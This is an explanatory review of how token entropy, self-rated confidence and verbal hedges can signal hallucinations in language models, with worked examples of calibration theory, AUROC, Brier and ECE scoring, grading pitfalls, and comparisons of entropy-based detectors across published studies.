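# Token entropy and verbal hedging as signs of what a language model does not know

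## What counts as a knowledge gap, and how a warning sign is scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that continue text. Given a prompt, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It follows the same procedure whether or not it has learned anything relevant, so an invented date of birth reads as fluently as a correct one. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations and have looked for signs of them for several years. One candidate is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is zero when one token has all of it. Other candidates are the model's judgment of whether its answer is right, given when asked, and hedges, which are words of doubt such as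 "I think" or "probably".

Whether any of these signs works depends partly on which failures count as knowledge gaps and how the sign is scored. A model can fail to answer for different reasons, only some of which show up in its probabilities, and the usual test scores measure different things.

### From a prompt to a set of probabilities

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a language model assigns each possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. These probabilities sum to one. Some providers release them as log-probabilities, or "logprobs", which are their natural logarithms. As *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains, raising e to the log-probability recovers the probability, so a log-probability of −0.105 means a probability of 0.9. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

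The model's token probabilities come from pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to reduce the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A token given probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, while one given probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so confident misses add much more to the average.

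Take a phrase that the training text continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. A model that gives the common continuation a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611. Raise the 0.7 to 0.9 and the loss goes up to 0.765; lower it to 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. No other number beats 0.7. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the general identity:

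H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the distribution of the data and q is the model's. The left side, the cross-entropy, is the average log loss. H(p) is the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using q where the truth is p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Log loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. This is why we expect calibration, meaning that confidence matches accuracy, so answers that get 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

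No real model reaches q = p, but a weaker version of the argument requires much less. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider every piece of text to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. They multiply all those probabilities by a common factor s, then rescale so that the total is one again. The steepness of the log loss at s = 1 equals δ, the gap between the share of probability that the model puts on this group and the group's real share of the training text. If δ is not zero, a slight change of s in one direction lowers the loss, and training that has settled at a minimum will already have made that change. The result concerns a single threshold, so it does not guarantee full calibration.

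In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the reasoning from tokens to the meanings of answers. Suppose that on some set of questions a model is 70% sure of its most likely answer but right only 60% of the time. Slightly lowering that answer's probability in all these cases would reduce the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvements remain. They assume that pretraining does find these improvements, which they call plausible and support with partial proofs. The model must also be able to predict, before writing anything, how its own answers would divide among different meanings. In more than 650 evaluations, on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models (pretrained and nothing more) that answered directly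 were well calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were not, as one would expect if a model cannot predict what answer its reasoning will reach.

The argument stops holding if developers switch to another objective during post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Almost every model the public uses has been through post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example dialogues, still with log loss, were better calibrated. The version that its developers had trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies was poorly calibrated. OpenAI's own plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and visibly worse calibration afterward.

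The log-loss argument also weakens as the generated text gets longer, because the model is trained to continue human text but in use continues its own. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) report in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that entropy per step drifts upwards as generated text grows, and that larger models accumulate this error at about the same rate as small ones. The argument is strongest for a base model giving a short, direct answer.

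Calibration is measured over a population of questions, so it reveals little about any single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Five ways to go wrong, or to look as if one had

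A knowledge gap is a question that the model cannot reliably answer correctly from what it learned. The plainest example is a question about a fact the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best openly available models, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

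*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown that a calibrated base model must make errors of this type at a certain rate on arbitrary facts, which can't be guessed from any pattern in the data. The later paper puts the minimum rate at roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model would be expected to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Uncertainty can, in principle, reveal this kind of gap. Nothing in the training text favours one date over another, so a model that matches the data should spread its probability over many dates. The three different birthdays show this uncertainty in the model's answers.

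A model may also have learned a fact but fail to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to distinguish this from never having learned the fact, without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight responses to each question. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually reproduces it when given the original article up to the point where the fact appears. It counts as known only if the model usually answers four separate questions correctly, covering two phrasings and both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, frontier models at the time of the study in early 2026, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without a reasoning step and 11–12% with one.

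Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since one success is enough to count a fact as "encoded" and one failure is enough to rule it out as "known". The definitions make it harder to explain why recall falls more than encoding for facts from less visited Wikipedia pages. For Gemini-3-Pro, encoding fell from 99.5% for the most visited pages to 94.5% for the least visited, while direct recall of encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

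If the model partly recalls several candidate answers, probability will spread across them and entropy will rise. But even when it knows the fact, the model may settle firmly on a related but wrong answer, and entropy will stay low. Calderon and colleagues found one encouraging sign for self-evaluation. Questions in the reverse direction were harder when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it only had to pick the answer from a list. Judging a proposed answer might therefore draw on knowledge that the model does not access when writing one.

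Entropy cannot distinguish facts a model never encoded from facts it encoded but cannot recall directly, and the remedies differ. In reasoning models, letting the model think first recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that it could not recall directly, compared with at most a fifth of the facts it had never encoded.

A model can also learn falsehoods from its training text. The log-loss argument doesn't help the user here, because log loss rewards agreement with the text, which may be wrong. If nine in ten documents that mention a date have it wrong, the model with the lowest loss gives the wrong date a probability of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". It produces a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with high probability or low entropy, which no measure of the model's uncertainty can be expected to find unless the sources disagreed. If the model is asked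 to check its answer, it relies on what it learned from the same sources. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sort errors in a similar way and conclude that methods which consult outside evidence are the most useful when the model's stored knowledge is unreliable. They consider uncertainty scores suited to unstable inference, where the model's reasoning varies between runs.

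Some questions have no answer. A user might ask what makes a happy life, or ask for the side effects of a drug that does not exist. The right response to the drug question is to reject the premise, and a model could do this if the unfamiliar name made phrases like "I can't find" or "I'm not aware of" more likely. It is less clear whether entropy helps, because once the model has accepted the premise, it can list side effects that are likely for any drug, such as nausea and headache, with low entropy.

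In the last case, entropy is high but the model has no knowledge gap. A well-informed model asked for a novel by Dickens can divide its probability among more than a dozen good replies. Entropy can also be high because one answer has several phrasings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and for this reason they expected calibration only when the model could see lettered options and reply with a single letter. Statisticians use "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from the question and "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention (declining to answer) for the aleatoric kind and retrieval or more training for the epistemic kind. Abstention seems sensible for an ambiguous medical question,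 but it would not help someone who asked for a Dickens novel, since any of them would do.

### Where to read the signal

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that token probabilities have an advantage over every other signal, which must be elicited or interpreted, because a model computes them whenever it generates text. But they measure how likely a string of text is, and estimating how likely an answer is to be right requires further work.

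Self-evaluation means asking the model directly about correctness. Kadavath and colleagues introduced two versions that later work still uses. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to a particular answer. They usually computed it with a small classifier trained on top of the model. A simpler variant is stated confidence, where the model writes a number, such as "80%".

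Hedges appear in the reply without the user asking for them, and for most users they are the only signal of uncertainty. They are also the hardest signal to put on a scale, because words like "probably" have no set numerical value.

The choice among these signals often depends on how much access one has to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, groups the methods by whether they need only the generated text, the probabilities as well, or the model's internal states too. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little until one knows which signal was measured.

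### Keeping score

Suppose a model has answered six questions, with a confidence for each, and someone has checked the answers. Each entry in the right-hand column shows the error rate if we keep only the answers in that row and the rows above it.

| Confidence | Outcome | Squared error | Halved confidence | Squared error after halving | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 | 0 |
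| 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 | 0 |
| 0.8 | wrong | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | right | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | wrong | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2/5 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 1/2 |

The most common score in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and three wrong answers have confidences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes nine pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.8, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889.

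AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Halving every confidence leaves it at 8/9, even though answers that are always right now have a stated confidence of 45%. This makes AUROC convenient for entropy, which is not a probability but can still rank answers from low to high. It is not useful to a person who reads "45%" and acts on it, because it doesn't measure whether answers with that confidence are right 45% of the time.

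The Brier score depends on the confidence values themselves. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and lower is better. The six squared errors add up to 1.07, so the score is 0.178. Halving the confidences worsens it to 0.220. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25, the usual baseline for knowing nothing about a yes-or-no outcome. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

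Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. With three bins of two answers, the gaps are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, and the ECE is 0.217. Splitting the same answers into two bins at 0.5 gives an ECE of 0.15. Six answers is a very small sample, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the choice of bins also changes the result in real studies, and that few authors justify their choice. A low ECE is not enough on its own, because reporting the overall accuracy of 0.5 as the confidence for all six questions would bring the ECE to zero but would no longer rank any answer above another.

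The risk-coverage curve is closest to the decision a user faces. It plots the error rate among the answers kept (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage), as the least confident answers are dropped. In the example, answering everything gives an error rate of one half. Dropping the two least confident answers lowers it to a quarter and reduces coverage by a third. Dropping more answers does not always reduce the error rate. Keeping only three raises it to a third, because the wrong answer with confidence 0.8 is still among them. Some authors plot accuracy against the share of questions rejected, which gives the same information.

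*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the curve in one number, the prediction-rejection ratio. It scales the area under the quality curve so that random rejection scores 0 and an oracle that always rejects the worst answers first scores 1. Averaging over the six possible cut-offs gives a ratio of about 0.82 for the example.

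*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts these measures by purpose, including ranking, calibration, the quality of the score as a probabilistic prediction, and usefulness for decisions. It also lists the area under the precision-recall curve, which researchers prefer when the numbers of right and wrong answers are very unequal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think AUROC is less useful for deployment than calibration, but that depends on the deployment. A hospital that can check only one answer in ten needs a good ranking and can ignore the scale of the scores. A program that weighs the harm of an error against the harm of a delay needs real probabilities. Developers' public reports won't help much in either case. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figure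 in any of them.

### How a test can mislead

All of these scores require someone or something to label each answer right or wrong. If the answer at 0.8 in the six-answer example was in fact right, but was worded in a way the grader failed to recognise, the true AUROC would be 1. That one bad label would have lowered the measured AUROC to 8/9.

Such grading errors are tolerable if they are random. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that random label errors at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5 and favour no method over another. Errors are a problem when they correlate with the score being tested, and the paper's main example is answer length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which are below one, so it shrinks with each additional token. Many studies grade by ROUGE, a measure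 of word overlap with a reference answer, and a common form of it gives long answers lower marks because of their surplus words. A long correct answer then gets both a low probability and a "wrong" label, and the method is credited with catching an error that didn't occur.

Santilli and colleagues ran eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, changing only the grading method. The ranking of the scores changed across the seven methods they tried. Answer length did fairly well under word-overlap grading but came last when another language model judged the answers. Four people each labelled 450 answers, and the model judges' grades matched their labels most closely. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using model judges, after comparing their grades with human labels on the task at hand.

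*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the most dramatic numbers. It tested perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability per token, on Mistral-7B's answers to real Google queries. The AUROC was 0.852 when the answers were graded with ROUGE and 0.584 when they were graded by a model. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that figure is relative to the lower score. Relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%, which still turns a strong detector into a weak one. This was the worst case in the study. With a Llama model on trivia questions, perplexity did better under the model judge (0.789 against 0.733). Results from before about 2025 that rely on word overlap are therefore suspect, though not all of them are necessarily too high.

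Length can also be a real warning sign, because a longer answer has more places to go wrong. In RAGTruth, a dataset where people marked unsupported passages by hand, the share of answers from Llama-2-13B with at least one such passage rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. Agnimo and colleagues found that token count alone reached an AUROC of 0.75 there, higher than every uncertainty score they tried. They therefore compare answers of similar length. Within each fifth, the AUROC of token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. The probability of the whole answer stayed informative on Mistral-7B (0.64 to 0.75) but dropped to around chance or below on both Llama models. A method that has not beaten token count has not yet shown much, though these figures come from small 2023 models and may not carry over to others.

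*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) notes that model judges misread evidence and search engines miss it, which limits the performance anyone can measure. Scores also depend on how a study treats "I don't know". *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues leave refusals out. Leaving them out removes the questions where the model's output already contains an explicit warning, so the resulting AUROC covers only the knowledge gaps without one.

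Answer keys can be incomplete too. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, mention a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field for which the key accepts only physics, so other correct answers count as hallucinations. They also argue, more broadly, that a detector can score well using the question alone, without detecting whether the model knows the particular fact. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a detector that only tells the two subjects apart will beat chance. So will one that only spots two-option questions, where a blind guess is right half the time.

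Test sets full of invented entities have an extreme form of the same problem. *HalluLens* (2025) makes fictional medicines by mixing words from a list of 250,000 real ones. It also has language models invent 1,950 names of businesses, events and brands, and uses a web search to confirm that they do not exist. This is a reasonable way to measure how often a model accepts a false premise, but a poor stand-in for gaps about real things, because models often recognise that such names are fictional. Seo and colleagues make a related objection to SelfAware, an older dataset that contrasts answerable questions with philosophical and subjective ones. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labelled "unanswerable" whatever the model has learned about mountains, so sorting the questions tests reading comprehension.

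Mixing questions about invented names with questions about real facts can inflate a detector's score a good deal. If eight out of ten wrong answers on a test concern invented names, a detector that flags all of those but does no better than chance on real facts has an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Agnimo and colleagues found that an uncertainty score's performance on one kind of question was a weak guide to its performance on another. They ranked 46 scores on four tasks: short factual answers, long factual texts, faithfulness to a supplied document, and refusal of invented entities. For a fixed model, the agreement between rankings on different tasks averaged between 0.09 and 0.13, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

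## Computing token entropy and how well it predicts errors

Token entropy condenses the model's probabilities for the next token into one number. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The first adds 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.095 and the second adds 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, so the entropy is 0.325. An even split between two tokens gives 0.693, and an even split among n tokens gives ln n. An entropy of 1.60 is therefore about the same as an even split among five tokens, since ln 5 is 1.61. The maximum for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which some recent Mistral models have, is 11.8.

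These figures are in nats, the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and 0.325 nats is 0.469 bits. Researchers use both, so anyone who borrows a threshold has to check the unit.

Entropy differs from the log-probability of the token the model wrote. In the 0.9/0.1 case, that log-probability is −0.105 or −2.303, depending on the token, while the entropy is 0.325 either way. Entropy also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI's interface and the vLLM serving library report log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the user chose for sampling. Software that reported them after adjusting for the sampling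 temperature would give different entropies. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.9/0.1 split becomes 0.988/0.012 and the entropy drops to 0.066.

### From tokens to an answer

An answer has many tokens, so we have to choose how to combine their entropies. Suppose a model responds to a question about a painter's death with "She died in March 1921.", and the six tokens have entropies of 0.02, 0.01, 0.05, 1.60, 0.10 and 0.02. Entropy is low for the phrasing and fairly low for the year once the month is written, but high for the month. Now suppose a wordier version of the model puts twelve predictable filler tokens in front of the same answer, each with an entropy of 0.02.

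| Score | Six-token answer | With twelve filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.80 | 2.04 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Maximum | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| First token | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Answer only (mean over "March 1921") | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The sum has the best theoretical basis because its average over many sampled answers approaches the entropy of the model's distribution over complete answers. A sum of 1.80 suggests about as much uncertainty as six equally likely answers. But every extra token can add to the sum, so it partly measures answer length, which causes the testing problems that Santilli and colleagues described.

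Dividing by the number of tokens removes that growth but lets filler lower the score. Here the filler cuts the mean by 62%, although the model is just as unsure about the month, so a threshold of 0.2 would catch the short answer and miss the long one. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens written, has the same problem. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) points out that perplexity and that average have the same AUROC, because taking an exponential doesn't change the ranking.

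The maximum token entropy ignores filler only if the filler is predictable. A longer answer has more chances to include a point where several wordings would do, which raises the maximum even if the answer is right. Suppose that 5% of the tokens in right answers have an entropy above the threshold for flagging an error, and that they occur independently. Then 26% of right answers with six tokens would be flagged, and 60% of those with eighteen.

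First-token entropy takes the least computation of these scores. It misses the problem in this example because the first token is "She". It can only work when the reply begins with the answer, and asking for only a name or date makes that more likely.

Scoring only the answer avoids both the filler and the framing words, but it requires a way to find the tokens that matter. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* includes a version for long texts that takes the maximum entropy within each named entity. In *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, Kaltchenko (2025) averages entropy over a short window that moves through the text, so he doesn't have to find those tokens first. He had GPT-4o transcribe scanned pages of mathematics and flagged the windows, usually ten tokens long, with the highest averages. Most of the transcription errors fell inside the flagged windows, though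 he used only a small, hand-picked set of pages. In the painter example, a three-token window centred on "March" would average 0.58.

### What a short list of log-probabilities hides

The entropy formula needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but providers that release log-probabilities usually give them only for the few most likely tokens. In late 2025, *Certain but not Probable?* reported a limit of 20 tokens for both OpenAI and DeepSeek. The total probability of the unlisted tokens is one minus the sum of the listed probabilities, but how that total is divided among them is unknown.

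One remedy is to treat all the hidden tokens as a single extra token, with probability p_tail:

Ĥ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − p_tail ln p_tail

where the sum now covers only the listed tokens. Kaltchenko proves that this can't exceed the true entropy. One way to see why is to split the choice of a token into two steps. The first step picks a listed token or "something else", and its entropy is Ĥ. The second step, which happens only in the "something else" case, picks one of the hidden tokens. Therefore

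H = Ĥ + p_tail × H_tail

where H_tail is the entropy of the second choice. Entropy is never negative, so Ĥ is a lower bound. It equals the true value only if the tail has no probability or one hidden token has all of it.

The bound is loosest when the model is most uncertain. Suppose a model is asked on which day of the month someone was born and gives each of 31 days the same probability. The true entropy is ln 31, or 3.43. With the top 20 tokens, the estimate is 2.58. With the top 5, it is 0.70, almost the same as for a model that splits its probability equally between two days (0.69). It makes sense to record p_tail next to the entropy because it distinguishes these two cases: it is 0.84 for the 31 days and 0 for the two days. Kaltchenko asked for more alternatives in his next request whenever p_tail exceeded 0.1.

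Such large tails seem to be uncommon. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) found that the top 5 tokens held 88–98% of the probability across 12 language models, and the top 20 held 95–99.7%. For 180,000 tokens from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, Moslonka and colleagues found a median probability outside the top 10 of below 0.0001. These typical figures are somewhat too reassuring, because most tokens in any text are easy to predict and a detector depends on the few that are not. Even omitting a 5% tail can leave out up to 0.59 nats of entropy if the tail spreads evenly over the rest of a 131,072-token vocabulary.

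Still, underestimating entropy does little harm to a detector that only ranks answers, as long as the order stays mostly the same. Moslonka and colleagues found that AUROC levelled off once they had about 8 to 10 log-probabilities per token. Shapiro and colleagues trained a detector on different numbers of log-probabilities and measured its F1, a score that balances missed errors against false alarms. F1 rose from 0.593 with one log-probability to 0.635 with five and 0.658 with ten, but only to 0.670 with twenty.

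Researchers also handle the tail in different ways. Moslonka and colleagues leave it out, which lowers the estimate further, while others rescale the listed probabilities so that they sum to one. Researchers can reuse an entropy threshold only if they calculate entropy the same way.

### How well entropy ranks right and wrong answers

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) linked entropy to hallucination before today's chatbots existed. Xiao and Wang took about 400 photograph captions from each of four small models and labelled the verbs as suitable or unsuitable for the image. With the best model, 3% of the verbs with an entropy of 0.8 or less were unsuitable, compared with 44% of those above 4.0. They also had a model describe tables from Wikipedia and ranked its sentences by mean entropy. People judged 99% of the sentences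 in the lowest-entropy twentieth faithful to the table, 79% in the middle twentieth and 41% in the highest.

These groups are far apart because they come from the extremes of the range. Across all the captions, the correlation between hallucination and uncertainty was weak, at 0.36 or less. Xiao and Wang explain that it can't be perfect because entropy combines the uncertainty among suitable words with the probability assigned to unsuitable ones, and only the second part concerns errors. For example, one model correctly wrote "motorcycle" with an entropy of 4.80 for a picture of a motorcycle covered in vines. For another picture, it wrote "cake" with an entropy of 5.29 when the objects were candles.

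Kadavath and colleagues had the same difficulty with much larger models. They sampled 200 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and estimated the entropy of the whole answer distribution, which underlies the sum in the painter example. They expected a model to repeat an answer it knew and to invent a different one each time if it didn't know. On trivia questions, entropy was indeed lower when the model was right. On programming problems, AUROC fell as the models got larger, because the larger models solved harder problems and often wrote many different correct programs. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that answer entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer, especially as models grow. Later work grouped the samples by meaning to address this problem.

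Their objection has less force for questions with one short answer, and most of the recent positive results come from such questions. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. They took the first token of the answer, skipping spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:", and rescaled its 100 highest probabilities to sum to one. Their confidence score is

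φ = 1 − H / ln 100

which is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely.

This score had an average AUROC of 0.820. Counting how many of ten sampled answers agreed in meaning with the model's main answer gave an AUROC of 0.793 and took about eleven times as much computation for generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six model-dataset pairs, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as matching. Combining the methods raised AUROC by 0.021 over the first token alone. Answer length does not seem to explain the result. On PopQA, the correlation between confidence and answer length almost vanished once they controlled for correctness. On TriviaQA, a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the models.

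The implications for choosing an entropy score are less clear, because Gabriel and Wang did not compare the first token with the mean, the maximum or the probability of the whole answer. The average also hides a large difference between the datasets, 0.875 on PopQA against 0.764 on TriviaQA. Some of the PopQA figure may come from the type of question, which is the shortcut that Seo and colleagues warned about. Questions about a person's occupation have a few common answers, while questions about a birthplace have thousands, so first-token entropy will differ between them even if the model knows both equally well.

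Moslonka and colleagues tested the mean, which they call the entropy production rate:

EPR = (1/n) Σⱼ H̃ⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and H̃ⱼ is the entropy of token j, in bits, computed from the top 15 probabilities. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of mean entropy ranged from 0.746 to 0.814 for four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. That is close to Gabriel and Wang's range of 0.727 to 0.794 for the first token on the same dataset, though with different models and prompts. SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten sampled answers, did better than mean entropy on one of the four models and worse on the other three.

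They then trained a logistic regression to improve on the plain mean. It gives a separate weight to each rank in the list of probabilities, so the second most likely token can count for more or less than the tenth. It also uses the highest value that each rank reaches anywhere in the answer, in case a single spike marks the error. This raised AUROC by an average of 0.07 on TriviaQA, to between 0.820 and 0.858. When they moved the trained detector to another set of factual questions, WebQuestions, its advantage over the plain mean shrank to 0.04. The plain mean itself fell further, from an average of 0.774 on TriviaQA to 0.653 on WebQuestions, so a result from one set of questions may not carry over to a team's own.

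Entropy did best when the missing knowledge was in a document. Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about one company's annual report and had the models answer them with and without the relevant pages. The plain mean of token entropy distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.731 to 0.910. Distinguishing them is easier than finding errors among answers given under the same conditions, but it is useful for a system that looks up documents before answering. They also report false alarms when high entropy reflects uncertainty about style, mostly near the beginning of an answer, so this problem may also affect first-token scores.

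The order of the entropies may also matter. Shapiro and colleagues trained a network with 5 million parameters to read each token's top 20 log-probabilities in order. It reached an F1 of 0.670 over ten kinds of task, while the best model that used only averages and similar summaries reached 0.430. The network's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for response length alone. However, they got their log-probabilities by running existing labelled responses through Llama 3.1-8B or Qwen 2.5-7B. The network therefore measures how predictable a response is to those models, which can differ from the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

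### Combining the mean with the maximum

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far, in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. They tested six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four OpenAI models, up to GPT-4.1, on eight question-answering datasets. For most of the 80 pairs of model and dataset, they collected 500 answers and had a language model mark them right or wrong.

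Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) combines the two summaries that failed in opposite ways in the painter example:

CES = √( F(h_mean) × F(h_max) )

F(z) is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers whose entropy is z or less. It puts both numbers on the same scale, from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a more suspicious answer. If 80% of the reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.30 and 98% have at most 1.60, the painter answer scores √(0.80 × 0.98) = 0.89. If 65% have at most 0.11, the padded version scores √(0.65 × 0.98) = 0.80, a much smaller drop than in the mean alone.

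Villani and colleagues begin their argument for the score by claiming that the whole distribution of entropies, not just its average, differs between right and wrong answers. To test this, they pooled the tokens from right and wrong answers separately and compared the two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. The difference was significant in 72 of the 80 combinations, with a median gap of 0.10. When they subtracted each group's mean to remove any simple shift and repeated the test, all 80 differences were significant. They read this as evidence that the shape of the distribution carries information of its own.

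The difference is easier to detect after centring, even though centring removes part of it, probably because many token entropies are close to zero and none can go below it. Suppose 80% of the tokens in right answers have an entropy of 0 and the rest have 1, while in wrong answers the split is 70% and 30%. The means are 0.2 and 0.3, and the largest gap between the cumulative curves is 0.10. Centring moves the zeros to −0.2 in right answers and −0.3 in wrong ones. Between those two points, the curve for wrong answers has already reached 0.7 while the curve for right answers is still at 0, so the gap is now 0.70. The mean determines the entire distribution in this example, so the shape adds no information. The centred test could therefore come out significant whether or not the shape helps to find errors.

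The AUROCs are a more direct test, and they show little benefit from the extra information.

| Score | Generations per question | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on representations of sampled answers | 10 | 0.665 |
| CES | 1 | 0.653 |
| Mean entropy | 1 | 0.652 |
| Kernel language entropy (spread of sampled meanings), three versions | 10 | 0.647–0.651 |
| Answer length | 1 | 0.562 |

CES beat mean entropy fairly consistently, but the median advantage within a combination was only 0.007. Even that may slightly overstate the advantage, because Villani and colleagues checked their formula against 44 variants on the same 80 combinations and built the reference curves from the same answers they scored. Reusing the answers probably matters little, since a reference set in which half the tokens came from wrong answers gave the same median AUROC as a clean one. That result also suggests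 that the calibration labels contribute almost nothing.

They also list perplexity as a separate baseline, but its AUROC equals that of mean entropy to three decimal places in all 80 combinations. They define the two quantities differently, so such a consistent match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The code may have computed perplexity from the mean entropy, in which case the comparison contains only one simple baseline instead of two.

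Entropy from one generation did about as well as most methods that need ten, and CES had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the combinations. But a median AUROC of 0.65 means that a wrong answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a right one about a third of the time. Six of the eight datasets also have little to do with knowledge gaps, because four supply a passage that contains the answer and two consist of arithmetic problems. On the two that ask for facts from memory, NQ-Open and BioASQ, the medians were 0.564 and 0.592 for the open models, not far above guessing, and 0.684 and 0.694 for the OpenAI models.

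### What the error guarantee assumes

Villani and colleagues also prove that the error rates of CES shrink exponentially as answers get longer. Let μ₀ be the mean token entropy in right answers, μ a cut-off above it, m the number of tokens and d the size of the vocabulary. The share of right answers that the test wrongly flags is at most

exp( −2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)² )

and a similar expression limits the share of wrong answers it misses.

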